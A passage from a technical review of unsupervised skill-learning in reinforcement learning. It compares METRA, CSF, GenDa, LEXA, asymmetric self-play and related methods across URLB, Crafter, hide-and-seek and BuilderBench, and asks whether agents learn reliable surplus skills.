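METRA replaces the KL divergence inside mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, the same measure of work that Yang and colleagues used for PWSEP. The objective becomes

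$$I_{\mathcal W}(S;Z) = \mathcal W\big(p(s,z),\, p(s)\,p(z)\big),$$

the work needed to turn the actual pairing of states and skills into a random pairing. Random pairing mixes up which skill reaches which state, so the work grows as the skills reach states farther apart.

PWSEP left open how to measure the distance between states. METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of time steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other. This distance doesn't depend on how the experimenter describes a state. That matters for camera images, which can differ in many pixels even when the robot has hardly moved.

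An agent can't compute the Wasserstein distance directly in a large environment, so Park, Rybkin and Levine simplified it. The agent learns an encoding $\phi(s)$ with as many numbers as the skill vector, under the constraint that two consecutive states are never more than 1 apart in the encoding. Its reward is

$$r_t = \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)^{\top} z,$$

which measures how far the step moved the agent in the direction that $z$ specifies. When one adds up these rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, all the states in between cancel, which leaves $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^{\top} z$. Each time step can move the encoding by at most 1. If $z$ has length 1, the agent's total reward therefore can't exceed the number of steps it would need to get from its starting state to its final state by the quickest route.

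METRA's reward removes the advantage that poses have under DIAYN. Suppose a walker takes 20 steps to settle into a pose and holds it for the rest of a 200-step episode. Its METRA reward adds up to at most 20, because the pose is 20 steps from the start. A walker that travels away for all 200 steps can get up to 200. With two equally likely skills, DIAYN's reward approaches $\ln 2$ per step, or about 139 for the episode, whether the skills are two poses or two directions of travel.

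METRA's reward also has a ceiling, set by the length of the episode, but an agent reaches it only if every skill takes it away from its starting point as fast as possible. Until then, it can always get more reward by going farther. METRA therefore supports the first premise of the argument for surplus skills, that agents keep getting more reward for new behaviour, much better than DIAYN does.

However, the objective favours breadth in the features of the state that take the most time steps to change. When the skill vector has only a few numbers, the encoding has to leave out most of the state, and it keeps those features. Park, Rybkin and Levine proved that a simplified, linear version amounts to principal component analysis, which summarises data by its directions of greatest spread, but with distance measured in time steps. With two numbers, the encodings for Ant and for a simulated humanoid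 came to represent position on the floor. They left out the arrangement of the limbs, because an agent can change that in a few steps. Larger skill spaces produced more variety. With 16 separate skills, half-cheetah learned to do a backflip and hold a still posture as well as run.

METRA also has difficulty with changes that are hard to reverse. A robot may take ten steps to fall off a ledge and a hundred to climb back, but distance in the encoding is the same in both directions, so METRA has to use the smaller number, which undervalues the climb. Park, Rybkin and Levine didn't consider this a serious problem in their test environments, where the agent can reverse most changes about as easily as it makes them.

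### Coverage, tasks and spare skills

Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods from several families. Ant and half-cheetah learned from exact states, while Quadruped, the humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen learned from images. No episode ended early when a body fell, and nobody told the agents to attend to their position. But the floors under Quadruped and the humanoid had a colour gradient, so those agents could work out their position from the images.

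To measure coverage, the researchers ran 48 randomly drawn skills and counted the one-by-one squares of floor that the body visited. METRA had the best coverage of the skill-learning methods in most environments, and it was the only method in the whole comparison that learned from images to move Quadruped or the humanoid around. LSD, which rewards ordinary distance between states, worked when the bodies learned from exact states but not when they learned from images. CIC left large parts of the floor unvisited despite its entropy reward.

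The comparison with knowledge-based methods, data-based methods and APS used a more generous count, which included every square the agent touched during training. METRA still came first in most environments. The exploration methods did reasonably well in the kitchen, but with Ant and the humanoid they kept finding new combinations of joint angles without crossing much of the floor.

This result is the opposite of URLB's in 2021, but the conditions differed. URLB had used one learning algorithm for all methods. Here the algorithms differed, so the researchers matched the methods by computing time. The measure also suits METRA, because its two-number encodings represent floor position. An exploration agent that had discovered many ways to arrange its legs would not score higher for them.

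The later tasks also suit METRA. A second policy learned to choose one of the frozen skills every 25 or 50 steps. In four of the five tasks, the agent had to reach target positions, and in the fifth, a half-cheetah had to jump hurdles. METRA came first or close to first on all five, but the comparison included only the skill-learning methods. None of the five tasks was among URLB's twelve.

A separate experiment gives evidence of skills beyond those tasks. The agents had to reach goals without further training, and METRA beat DIAYN, LSD and LEXA (which trains an exploring policy and a goal-reaching policy side by side) in all five environments. The humanoid's goals lay up to 10 units from the origin along each axis, compared with 5 in the task for the second policy, so three-quarters of the goal area was outside that task's range.

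The humanoid doesn't need a separate skill for the farther goals, so its ability to reach them doesn't show that it has surplus skills. The skill that takes it north-east to a target 4 units away will also take it towards one 9 units away in the same direction if the skill runs for longer. Removing that skill would make the humanoid worse at reaching the nearer target, so the skill is needed. A test with random targets in every direction uses every heading the agent has.

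Half-cheetah is a better case. Its goals lay on both sides of the start, so an agent had to run both forwards and backwards to reach them all. If the only test were the hurdles, which require forward movement, running backwards would probably be surplus, because some goals reward it and the hurdle score should be the same without it. The still posture could count as surplus only if the wider pool included a task that rewarded it. Park, Rybkin and Levine didn't test this by removing skills. They counted completed tasks only in the kitchen. For half-cheetah and the other moving bodies, they measured how far from the goal the agent finished. Those distances show that METRA was more accurate than the methods it was compared with, but they don't establish how reliable its skills were.

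### Mutual information with a term missing

The METRA paper presented its method as an alternative to mutual information. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argued that the older theory of mutual information skill learning can explain most of METRA's success.

Zheng and colleagues began with the constraint that consecutive states are never more than 1 apart in the encoding. METRA enforces it with a single adjustable penalty for all pairs of states, which can control only the average. When they trained METRA on Ant for 20 million steps, the average squared distance between consecutive encoded states was 0.9884, close to the limit of 1, but the individual values were spread widely around it. An encoded distance can therefore exceed the number of steps between two states, so the calculation for the walker's pose describes the objective METRA was designed for, not exactly the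 one it optimises.

They then showed that the way METRA learns its encoding is approximately contrastive learning. For the change in the encoding over one step, $\Delta = \phi(s') - \phi(s)$, a contrastive lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions is the average of

$$\Delta^{\top} z \;-\; \log \mathbb E_{z'}\big[\exp(\Delta^{\top} z')\big],$$

where $z'$ is a skill drawn at random. The left-hand term is high when the agent moves in the direction of its own skill. The right-hand term subtracts the score that the same movement would get, roughly speaking, from other skills. METRA's penalty approximates this right-hand term. When Zheng and colleagues trained the encoding on the contrastive bound itself, METRA's coverage on Ant stayed the same, so it didn't need the Wasserstein distance for that part of the algorithm.

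The policy's reward, however, contains only the left-hand term. For example, suppose the encoding is a single number and there are two equally likely skills, $z = +1$ and $z = -1$. If the agent moves a distance $d$ in the direction its skill specifies, the full expression equals $d - \ln\cosh d$, while METRA's reward is $d$.

| Distance moved in the encoding | Reward with both terms | METRA's reward |
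|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 5 |

With both terms, the reward levels off at $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, the same ceiling as DIAYN with two skills. Once a movement is large enough to identify the skill, a larger one adds almost no reward. Without the right-hand term, moving farther always increases the reward. Zheng and colleagues therefore call that term anti-exploration. When they restored it to their own method's reward, the agent failed to discover skills on Ant.

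They describe the remaining reward as a lower bound on an information bottleneck, which is the mutual information between transitions and skills minus the mutual information between transitions and their encoded changes. Like METRA's inventors, they found that rewarding plain mutual information isn't enough. The two groups' remaining disagreement is over whether the better reward is a Wasserstein distance or mutual information with an adjustment that encourages exploration.

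Zheng and colleagues used their analysis to build a simpler method, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF). Its coverage matched the best earlier methods in four of six environments. It was much better than METRA's in Robobin, where a robot arm pushes objects, and worse on Quadruped. For goal reaching, they measured the share of the episode that the agent spent at the goal. This is stricter than counting success whenever the agent touches the goal, because an agent can touch the goal while running past it. CSF did better on Ant, and METRA did slightly better on Quadruped, the humanoid and the kitchen tasks.

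Both CIC and METRA shape their encoding by using contrastive learning to relate skills to transitions, and both leave out of the reward a term that exact mutual information would include. Agents did worse when researchers put such a term back. But METRA is the better example of a competence reward that works, because its reward still contains $z$. An agent that moves in the wrong direction for its skill therefore loses reward, whereas CIC rewards unusual transitions under any skill.

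### Replacing the learner

CIC and METRA improved results by changing what the agent is rewarded for, whereas Rajeswar and colleagues changed what it carries over to the later task. They used URLB with images as input and replaced the benchmark's learning algorithm with DreamerV2, which trains a network called a world model to predict how the environment will respond to actions. The actor and critic then train mostly on sequences generated by the world model.

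The intrinsic reward has a smaller role when agents learn a world model. In the original URLB agents, both the actor and the critic were trained to maximise the intrinsic reward, which becomes irrelevant once the agent is given a task. A world model learns from what happened in the environment, whichever reward led the agent there, so using one tests how much the three families differ in the experience they collect.

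Rajeswar and colleagues pretrained the new agent with four knowledge-based methods, one data-based method (APT), two competence-based methods (DIAYN and APS), and random actions. All three families now improved overall with longer pretraining. In URLB's image results from 2021, only the knowledge-based methods had improved, and only slightly. Knowledge-based and data-based pretraining still did better on Walker and Quadruped, while competence-based pretraining and random actions did better on Jaco.

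In 2021, competence-based methods had done worst on Jaco, where APS scored almost nothing from images. To see what had made the difference, Rajeswar and colleagues varied which pretrained networks the agent kept for fine-tuning. Keeping the world model brought the largest gain. Keeping the critic consistently hurt performance, as expected, since it had been trained to predict a different reward. Keeping the actor helped a little on Walker and a lot on Quadruped, but hurt performance on Jaco.

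They attribute this to Jaco's sparse reward, since the arm earns nothing until it comes near the target. Policies trained to explore tend to move the arm far from where it starts, and usually away from the target too. A fresh actor moves the arm around near its starting position and is more likely to find the reward. When they made the rewarded area smaller, keeping the pretrained actor did more harm.

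This probably accounts for part of the decline in the 2021 results, where agents kept both the actor and the critic. An APS arm could have gathered useful experience for two million steps and still started poorly on the reaching tasks because of the behavior it had learned. With exact states as input, APS's score fell from 153 to 65, but the experiment doesn't isolate that behavior as the cause. It also doesn't show that skills gave competence-based methods their lead on Jaco, because random actions, which involve no skills, did well there too.

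The agent that finally came close to solving the benchmark used a knowledge-based reward, Latent Bayesian Surprise (LBS), which is high when a new image changes the world model's estimate of the current situation. With LBS, selective fine-tuning and a planner that searches through imagined actions, it reached an average normalised score of 93.6 per cent. Several comparisons show where that score came from:

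| Agent, learning from images | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV2 without pretraining | 28.2% |
| Disagreement, with URLB's original learner | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore, a version of Disagreement for world models | 76.6% |
| Plan2Explore with selective fine-tuning and the planner | 88.9% |
| LBS with selective fine-tuning and the planner | 93.6% |

Replacing one knowledge-based reward with another added about 5 points, and better adaptation added about 12. Moving from Disagreement to Plan2Explore, which uses the same reward idea but adds a world model, nearly doubled the score. Rajeswar and colleagues also extended pretraining to five million steps, and scores mostly rose or held steady. The score for APS on Jaco fell only slightly between four and five million steps. Long pretraining therefore doesn't necessarily cause the steep decline seen in 2021.

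These scores measure performance only on the twelve test tasks. A world model could also hold knowledge of how the environment responds in situations that no test task visits, but this would count as a surplus skill only if it produced reliable behaviour. Rajeswar and colleagues pretrained an agent with Plan2Explore, gave it a predictor of the task reward, and had it plan with the world model without any fine-tuning. It did better than an agent that had practised the task for 100,000 steps without pretraining, but its performance was generally weak, and the same planner did much better after fine-tuning. The model had learned much that was useful for the tasks but was not accurate enough to supply finished skills.

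### Skills that fail away from the starting point

Park, Choi and colleagues warned in 2022 that skills might work only from familiar starting states. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, found that METRA has this problem. METRA's agents begin every pretraining episode at the same spot, and the policy receives the body's position on the floor as part of the state. When the researchers ran the same skill vectors from other starting points, the paths changed, and a skill could take the agent in a different direction than it had from the centre.

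GenDa builds on METRA and gives the policy a filtered version of the state. One network learns to keep the information that METRA's encoding $\phi(s)$ lacks. Since $\phi(s)$ mainly represents where the body is, the filtered state mainly represents how its limbs are arranged. The policy therefore can't learn to rely on the body's location.

GenDa also corrects a fault in how METRA reuses old experience. The replay buffer stores each episode with the skill vector that produced it, but the meaning of a vector changes as the agent learns. An episode stored under a vector that used to mean "north" becomes misleading if the same vector later means "east". GenDa relabels each old episode with the direction the agent actually travelled according to the current encoding:

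$$z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)}{\lVert \phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)\rVert}.$$

With relabelling alone, the encoding could collapse and give every episode the same direction, so training includes another term that keeps the directions spread out.

In the main test, a second policy had to use frozen skills to reach a random goal. The body started in either its usual place or a random one. The table gives success rates for agents that learned from exact states.

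| Body and starting place | METRA | CSF | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Quadruped, usual | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, random | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Dog, usual | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Dog, random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

On Quadruped, METRA did as well as GenDa from the usual starting place but almost always failed from a random one. The second policy had only 20,000 steps of training, so its slow learning may explain some of the failures. It can't easily explain them all, because GenDa did well with the same amount of training, and METRA's paths changed with the starting place even when a skill ran without a second policy. The drop was smaller with images as input, where METRA's success rate fell from 0.60 to 0.30 on Quadruped and from 0.35 to 0.16 on the humanoid.

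Researchers usually measure coverage by running every skill from the starting place where it was learned, which weakens coverage as evidence of spare skills. Park, Oh and colleagues tested a version of GenDa without the filter, and it had high coverage in pretraining but struggled with tasks that began elsewhere. The spare skills that METRA appears to have may therefore be available only at the start of an episode.

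GenDa's skills are better candidates. The humanoid used them to get through an easy maze with a success rate of 0.78 and a hard one with a rate of 0.41, compared with 0.19 and 0 for METRA. The filter also helped in unfamiliar surroundings. When the researchers replaced the coloured floor under Quadruped with a single colour, GenDa kept 81 per cent of its coverage, compared with 41 per cent without the filter. Longer pretraining did no clear damage. As pretraining went from two to ten million steps, the humanoid's average success rose on three tasks out of four. It fell on the fourth from 0.77 to 0.68, which was within the variation between seeds.

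These tests show that the same skills work in more situations, not that the agent has more skills than its tasks need. For example, an agent must be able to walk in a chosen direction both in a maze and on an open floor. Park, Oh and colleagues compared GenDa only with other competence-based methods, so their results don't show whether such methods outperform curiosity or broad exploration. They also acknowledge that rewarding distance measured in time steps encourages large movements and hinders the small, precise ones needed to handle objects, so an agent trained this way may learn to cross a room in every direction without learning to pick anything up.

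## Unsupervised agents in richer environments

A walker on an empty floor can only move its own limbs. It can learn gaits, postures and directions of travel, and most of the skills in the experiments so far were of those kinds. This may be because the training methods are weak or because these environments offer little else to learn.

An environment that could help settle this question would contain many objects for the agent to move or use. Its skills would build on one another, so that the agent has to make a tool before it can mine stone, for example. These two features leave room for surplus skills. To make those skills detectable, the designers would set the tests independently of training, so that an agent couldn't score well just because the tests resemble its intrinsic reward. URLB has independent tests, but its walker has no objects to use.

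### Curiosity in Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new world of 64 by 64 squares, and the player sees only the nine-by-seven area around it. The game has a fixed list of 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, to collect a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and the player can mine stone only with a wooden pickaxe made at a table.

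Holding a pose is useless here because a player that does nothing runs out of food and water and dies. Hafner notes that agents in earlier environments could often survive by doing nothing, which allowed degenerate solutions to intrinsic rewards.

He trained each agent for a million steps, with ten seeds per method. Three agents received a reward for each achievement, and the best of these was DreamerV2. RND and Plan2Explore received only an intrinsic reward, and another agent chose actions at random. RND and Plan2Explore are both knowledge-based, so the experiment shows how much an agent discovers through curiosity alone but doesn't test competence rewards.

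The score combines the 22 success rates in a way that favours breadth:

$$S = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\Big) - 1,$$

where $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement $i$. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0 to 1 per cent adds 0.69 to the sum, while raising the rate for wood from 90 to 95 per cent adds only 0.05. The table follows one chain of achievements, in per cent.

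| Achievement | Random actions | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2, with reward | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Place a table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 85.7 | 100 |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 59.6 | 100 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42.7 | 100 |
| Collect coal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14.7 | 86 |
| Place a furnace | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 32 |
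| Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53 |
| Overall score | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 50.5 |

The curious agents placed a table almost four times as often as the random agent, but they rarely got much further. Hafner found it encouraging that they occasionally collected coal or made a stone sword without any reward. However, collecting stone in one episode out of 170 is far too unreliable to count as a surplus skill.

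The score also counts every episode of training, including accidental successes and tasks the agent later abandoned. It therefore measures how widely an agent explored, not what it could still do at the end of training. Hafner chose it partly because a curious agent may lose interest in a task after performing it a few times.

A million steps is a short time to learn 22 achievements, but DreamerV2 learned much more in that time with a reward. When Hafner trained it for 50 million steps, it also learned to dig tunnels, build bridges across lakes and wall itself into caves at night. None of these is an achievement, but they probably helped the agent survive long enough to earn more reward, so they would count as needed skills. They still show that a rich environment can lead an agent to learn varied behaviour from a simple task reward.

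### Hide-and-seek and its transfer tests

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's hide-and-seek study, provides more direct evidence about the environment. The researchers trained teams of simulated hiders and seekers in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite score. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

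The hiders first learned to run away. After about 25 million episodes, they were building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers had learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the area. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too.

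How far the agents got through this sequence depended on the environment. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared, even with one agent per team and a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, only four appeared when the sizes of the teams and the number and shape of the boxes varied, and only two when each team had a single agent. Since the reward was the same throughout, a simpler environment evidently gave the agents less reason to develop new strategies. The amount of training data also mattered, since agents that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached the fourth stage.

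Agents playing hide-and-seek are rewarded for winning, not for acquiring skills, so this is not competence-based pretraining. It is a useful comparison because an improving opponent can keep creating a need for new skills.

Baker and colleagues compared it with count-based exploration, a data-based method that pays

$$r = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

for visiting state $s$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits so far. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. When the count included only the positions of the boxes, the agent moved them around a lot. When it also included their rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, the boxes moved much less. RND did only slightly better than counting with the full observations. A richer environment has more details that can vary, so an exploring agent can keep finding new states without doing anything useful with the objects.

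The researchers then fine-tuned the agents on five tests that they had designed separately from the game.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Report how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than count-based pretraining |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
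| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on up to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as no pretraining, but slightly slower learning |

Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek pretraining with count-based pretraining and no pretraining. Hide-and-seek didn't help with building a shelter, although the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. On both construction tests, an agent saved during the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled in the network for fine-tuning to reuse them, and that the gains on other tests came from reusing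 learned features. Their procedure may have made reuse harder, because it replaced the last layer of each pretrained network with random weights.

The agents had clearly learned more than most of these tests required. For example, the shelter test has no ramps, so an agent that could still use one to climb over a wall wouldn't need that skill there. But fine-tuning scores can't show whether the agent kept the skill, and the shelter result suggests that an agent may fail to use even a skill that closely matches the test.

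### Practising goals the agent finds for itself

Two other studies used competence rewards in the older sense of rewarding an agent for reaching goals. The first, *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021), introduced LEXA, one of the methods in the METRA comparison. LEXA divides pretraining between two policies that share a world model. The explorer earns a knowledge-based reward like Disagreement's. The achiever, which is the competence-based part, takes a random image from the agent's past experience as its goal and earns reward for getting close to it.

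The researchers tested the pretrained achiever, without further training, on 40 goals they had chosen, each specified by an image. Some goals were poses for Walker and Quadruped. Others required a robot arm to move blocks between bins or operate kitchen objects such as a cabinet or a light switch. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Method | Kitchen | Bins | Quadruped | Walker |
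|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN with LEXA's explorer | 0 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 0.3 |
| DDL, which practises goals without a separate explorer | 0 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
| LEXA, closeness measured in time steps | 37.5 | 69.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| LEXA, closeness measured by image similarity | 6.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 73.1 |

The first row comes close to a direct comparison between the two meanings of competence. DIAYN used the same explorer and the same kind of world model as LEXA, but it was rewarded for distinguishable skills, and it did far worse. It may sometimes have failed despite having learned a suitable skill, because it relied on an extra network to choose a skill for each goal image. Still, it reached almost none of the walker's goal poses, even though its reward tends to favour poses, perhaps because it had learned different poses from the ones the researchers asked for.

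Agents also needed to explore. DDL practised reaching goals but never succeeded in the kitchen. In a separate experiment on the bins, LEXA without its explorer failed to discover the more interesting tasks.

Mendonca and colleagues also compared LEXA with Plan2Explore, which has the same exploration reward but doesn't practise goals. On standard tasks without further practice, LEXA scored 957 to Plan2Explore's 331 for making the walker stand, and 937 to 66 on a difficult reaching task. Plan2Explore was slightly or moderately ahead on three of the other five tasks. The comparison is rough, because LEXA received goal images while Plan2Explore needed the reward function, and LEXA's scores came from runs the researchers stopped early. But the two large gaps suggest that practising goals can turn exploration into usable behaviour.

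How LEXA measured closeness to a goal affected which skills it learned. With image similarity, the agent focused on matching the robot's own position, which worked for poses but led it to neglect objects. Measuring closeness in time steps, as METRA does, gave objects more weight. That change raised success in the kitchen from 6 to 37.5 per cent but halved it for the walker.

LEXA chose practice goals at random. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) kept LEXA's two rewards but chose goals based on the exploration they would make possible.

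### Goals from an opponent

The second study, *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021), used Alice and Bob to choose goals for a simulated robot arm. Alice rearranges objects on a table, and Bob has to produce the same arrangement from the same starting position. Bob earns reward for each object in place and more for completing the arrangement. Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails, so she learns to set goals that he can't yet reach. Every goal is possible because Alice has to reach it first.

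Plappert and colleagues tested Bob on pushing, flipping, picking up and stacking one or two blocks, four kinds of task that were not used in training. Bob learned all of them. Agents trained directly on a mixture of these tasks made no progress without a curriculum. Even with a curriculum that combined all the researchers' hand-designed steps, they never learned to pick up or stack blocks.

In a larger version with up to ten objects, Bob completed many unfamiliar tasks, including some with objects it had never seen. It had more trouble catching a rolling ball, building with curved pieces and stacking more than three blocks in order.

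This study has some of the best evidence for surplus skills. Alice discovered goals outside the block tests, such as lifting several blocks at once, or building a tower and steadying it with part of the arm. Bob eventually learned to reach such goals too. Plappert and colleagues showed examples and measured Bob's average success against Alice, but their results don't establish whether each unusual skill was reliable enough to count as surplus.

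Bob's success was only partly due to the reward. Whenever Bob failed, it also learned by imitating the actions Alice had used to reach the goal. When the researchers removed this imitation, Bob failed every test. They had also restricted the goals to arrangements of objects and ruled out any goal for which Alice hadn't moved anything, so any unexpected skills Bob learned would involve objects.

### BuilderBench

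*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, October 2025, revised July 2026) has the most demanding tests of any of these studies. In each of its 51 tasks, a simulated robot must build a structure out of cubes, and many tasks require more than putting each cube in its place.

In one task, for example, the robot must build a T shape with two cubes resting side by side on a third. The cubes are 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube is 2 centimetres from the middle, directly above the edge of the lower cube, which makes the structure unstable. If the robot turns the lower cube by 45 degrees, its corners extend 2.8 centimetres from the middle and can support both upper cubes. Another task gives target positions for three cubes, but the robot needs two more as counterweights.

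Ghugare and colleagues tested agents based on three language models, GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with ready-made actions for picking up and placing cubes. The agents that could make several attempts and keep notes from one attempt to the next averaged more than 90 per cent success on the easy tasks. According to the paper's abstract, no agent solved a non-trivial task, but in the results section the best one, which used Gemini 3 Flash, solved two of the 27 hard tasks. On the T shape, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 tried the obvious placement three times before concluding that the structure couldn't stand without support.

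The researchers ran each combination only once, and newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores shouldn't be taken as the limit of what language-model agents can do now.

They also provide little evidence about surplus skills. Under the revised protocol, the agent receives the target structure at the start and can practise building it for any number of episodes. This tests whether an agent can explore to solve a known problem. The protocol has no phase in which the agent learns without a task, and the score doesn't count learning to build anything else. A language-model agent also brings knowledge from its training on human writing, so its success wouldn't show what it had learned from an intrinsic reward.

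An appendix describes a different protocol that is closer to unsupervised pretraining. The agent explores without seeing any target and then has to build the test structures. Ghugare and colleagues tried several methods in a simpler simulator with a free-moving gripper. One of them, MEGA, practises reaching states it has seldom visited. Another, SFL, practises goals whose outcome is most variable. If the agent reaches a goal with probability $p$, the variance of its success is

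$$p(1-p),$$

which is 0 for goals that are impossible or already mastered and highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Both methods train the agent to reach goals, so they reward competence in the older sense, although MEGA chooses its goals in a data-based way. RND served as a comparison, with a curiosity bonus added to MEGA's choice of goals.

MEGA completed both tasks with one cube and made some progress with two, but neither MEGA nor SFL achieved anything significant with three. Not knowing the target can't be the only reason. Other agents that trained from scratch knew the target and earned more reward as each cube got closer to its place, but they also stopped succeeding as the structures got harder and used more cubes.

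### Environment, goals and reward

Poor environments can't fully explain the modest results on URLB. Plan2Explore did well there after fine-tuning, but in Crafter, which has far more to learn, it scored only slightly above random actions. The two benchmarks use different measures, but the low success rates in Crafter show that more opportunities to learn don't always produce more reliable skills. When agents have a better source of practice, changing the environment can make a large difference, as adding walls did in hide-and-seek.

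The goal space determines which surplus skills an agent is likely to learn. An agent that can choose any image as a goal may spend much of its time practising poses, while one whose goals concern objects has to learn to manipulate them. Object goals therefore make useful surplus skills more likely, but part of the credit then belongs to the designer who chose those goals, as it did when DIAYN's discriminator was given only Ant's position.

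In these studies, the evidence for competence rewards is mainly about practising goals. LEXA and asymmetric self-play produced skills that worked on unfamiliar goals, but LEXA needed a curiosity reward to find goals worth practising, and Bob needed Alice's demonstrations. DIAYN's poor results in LEXA's environments are evidence against rewarding distinguishable skills, though they don't rule out newer methods such as METRA. A clearer test would pretrain METRA, a goal-practising agent and a curious agent in Crafter for the same number of steps, then measure which of the 22 achievements each can produce on request. If the later tasks included only collecting wood, an agent that could also make a pickaxe and mine stone on request would have at least two surplus skills.

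## How pretrained skills are used on a new task

An agent can have a skill and still not use it when a task calls for it. Whether it uses the skill depends a lot on how researchers apply the pretrained agent to the new task, which they do in four main ways.

| Route | What it keeps | What it discards | Practice on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all the weights | The pretrained networks, as a starting point | Any behaviour that training on the task overwrites | 100,000 steps in URLB |
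| Choose one skill and fine-tune it | The networks and one skill vector | Every other skill vector | The same, including a few thousand steps for choosing |
| Train a controller over frozen skills | All the skills, unchanged | The chance to improve any of them | 20,000 steps in GenDa's main test |
| Choose a skill from the reward alone (zero-shot use) | All the skills, and usually a sample of old experience | Nothing | None |

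Knowledge-based and data-based agents have no skill vector to choose, so in URLB they take the first route. Nothing in the procedure preserves behaviour that the task doesn't reward, and fine-tuning can also add behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) excludes both fine-tuning and planning from zero-shot use because both can produce policies that the pretrained agent didn't contain. A good score after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning therefore doesn't show whether the agent found a skill it already had or learned one during those steps.

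### How CIC chooses its skill

CIC, developed by Laskin and colleagues, takes the second route. It uses the first 4,000 of the 100,000 fine-tuning steps, or four episodes, to choose a skill vector. The vector has 64 numbers, too many to search one at a time, so CIC gives all 64 the same value and sweeps that value from 0 to 1. Increments of 0.1 give 11 candidates, each tried for about 360 steps if the time is divided equally. The agent then fixes the vector that earned the most reward on the task, and its actor and critic train with that vector alone for the remaining 96,000 steps.

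The sweep covers very little of what the agent practised. A grid with the same spacing in all 64 dimensions would have about $4 \times 10^{66}$ points, and the sweep tries only 11. Those 11 vectors are also unusual. In pretraining, the algorithm draws each of the 64 numbers separately, so a typical vector mixes high and low values that average close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. A vector in which every number is 0.1 is unlike anything the agent has practised. The policy may still respond to it sensibly, since networks often generalise, but the sweep would probably miss a walking skill that the agent practised under some mixed vector.

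Even so, the sweep beat the alternatives that Laskin and colleagues tried at this budget. These were a vector of zeros, a random vector, and two versions of the cross-entropy method, which samples several vectors, keeps the best and samples again near them. On Quadruped's standing and running tasks, they reported that the choice of value made a substantial difference to the score before any further training, but they showed this only in a plot and gave no figures. They also acknowledged that the sweep isn't an optimal way to sample skills.

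CIC's high scores on URLB thus come from one skill and a lot of practice. If getting up and walking were separate skills, an agent that had to do one and then the other would have to choose one skill and relearn the other.

### A controller over frozen skills

A controller, like the second policy in the METRA and GenDa tests, can use more than one pretrained skill by switching between them. It also has fewer decisions to learn. If it chooses a skill every 25 or 50 steps, as in METRA's tests, it makes eight or four choices over 200 steps, while an ordinary policy would have to choose joint forces 200 times.

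This route requires highly reliable skills, because each one has to start wherever the previous one stopped. METRA's humanoid had learned to travel in many directions, but its controller almost always failed from random starting places, while GenDa's succeeded about two times in three.

Since the skills don't change, a controller's success is better evidence that the agent already had the movements the task needs than a fine-tuning score is. Failure is harder to interpret, because the controller may have needed more training, or no sequence of the available skills would have worked. For example, a humanoid whose skills only let it turn in wide curves can't get round a tight corner, however well the controller chooses among them.

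### From a reward to a skill vector

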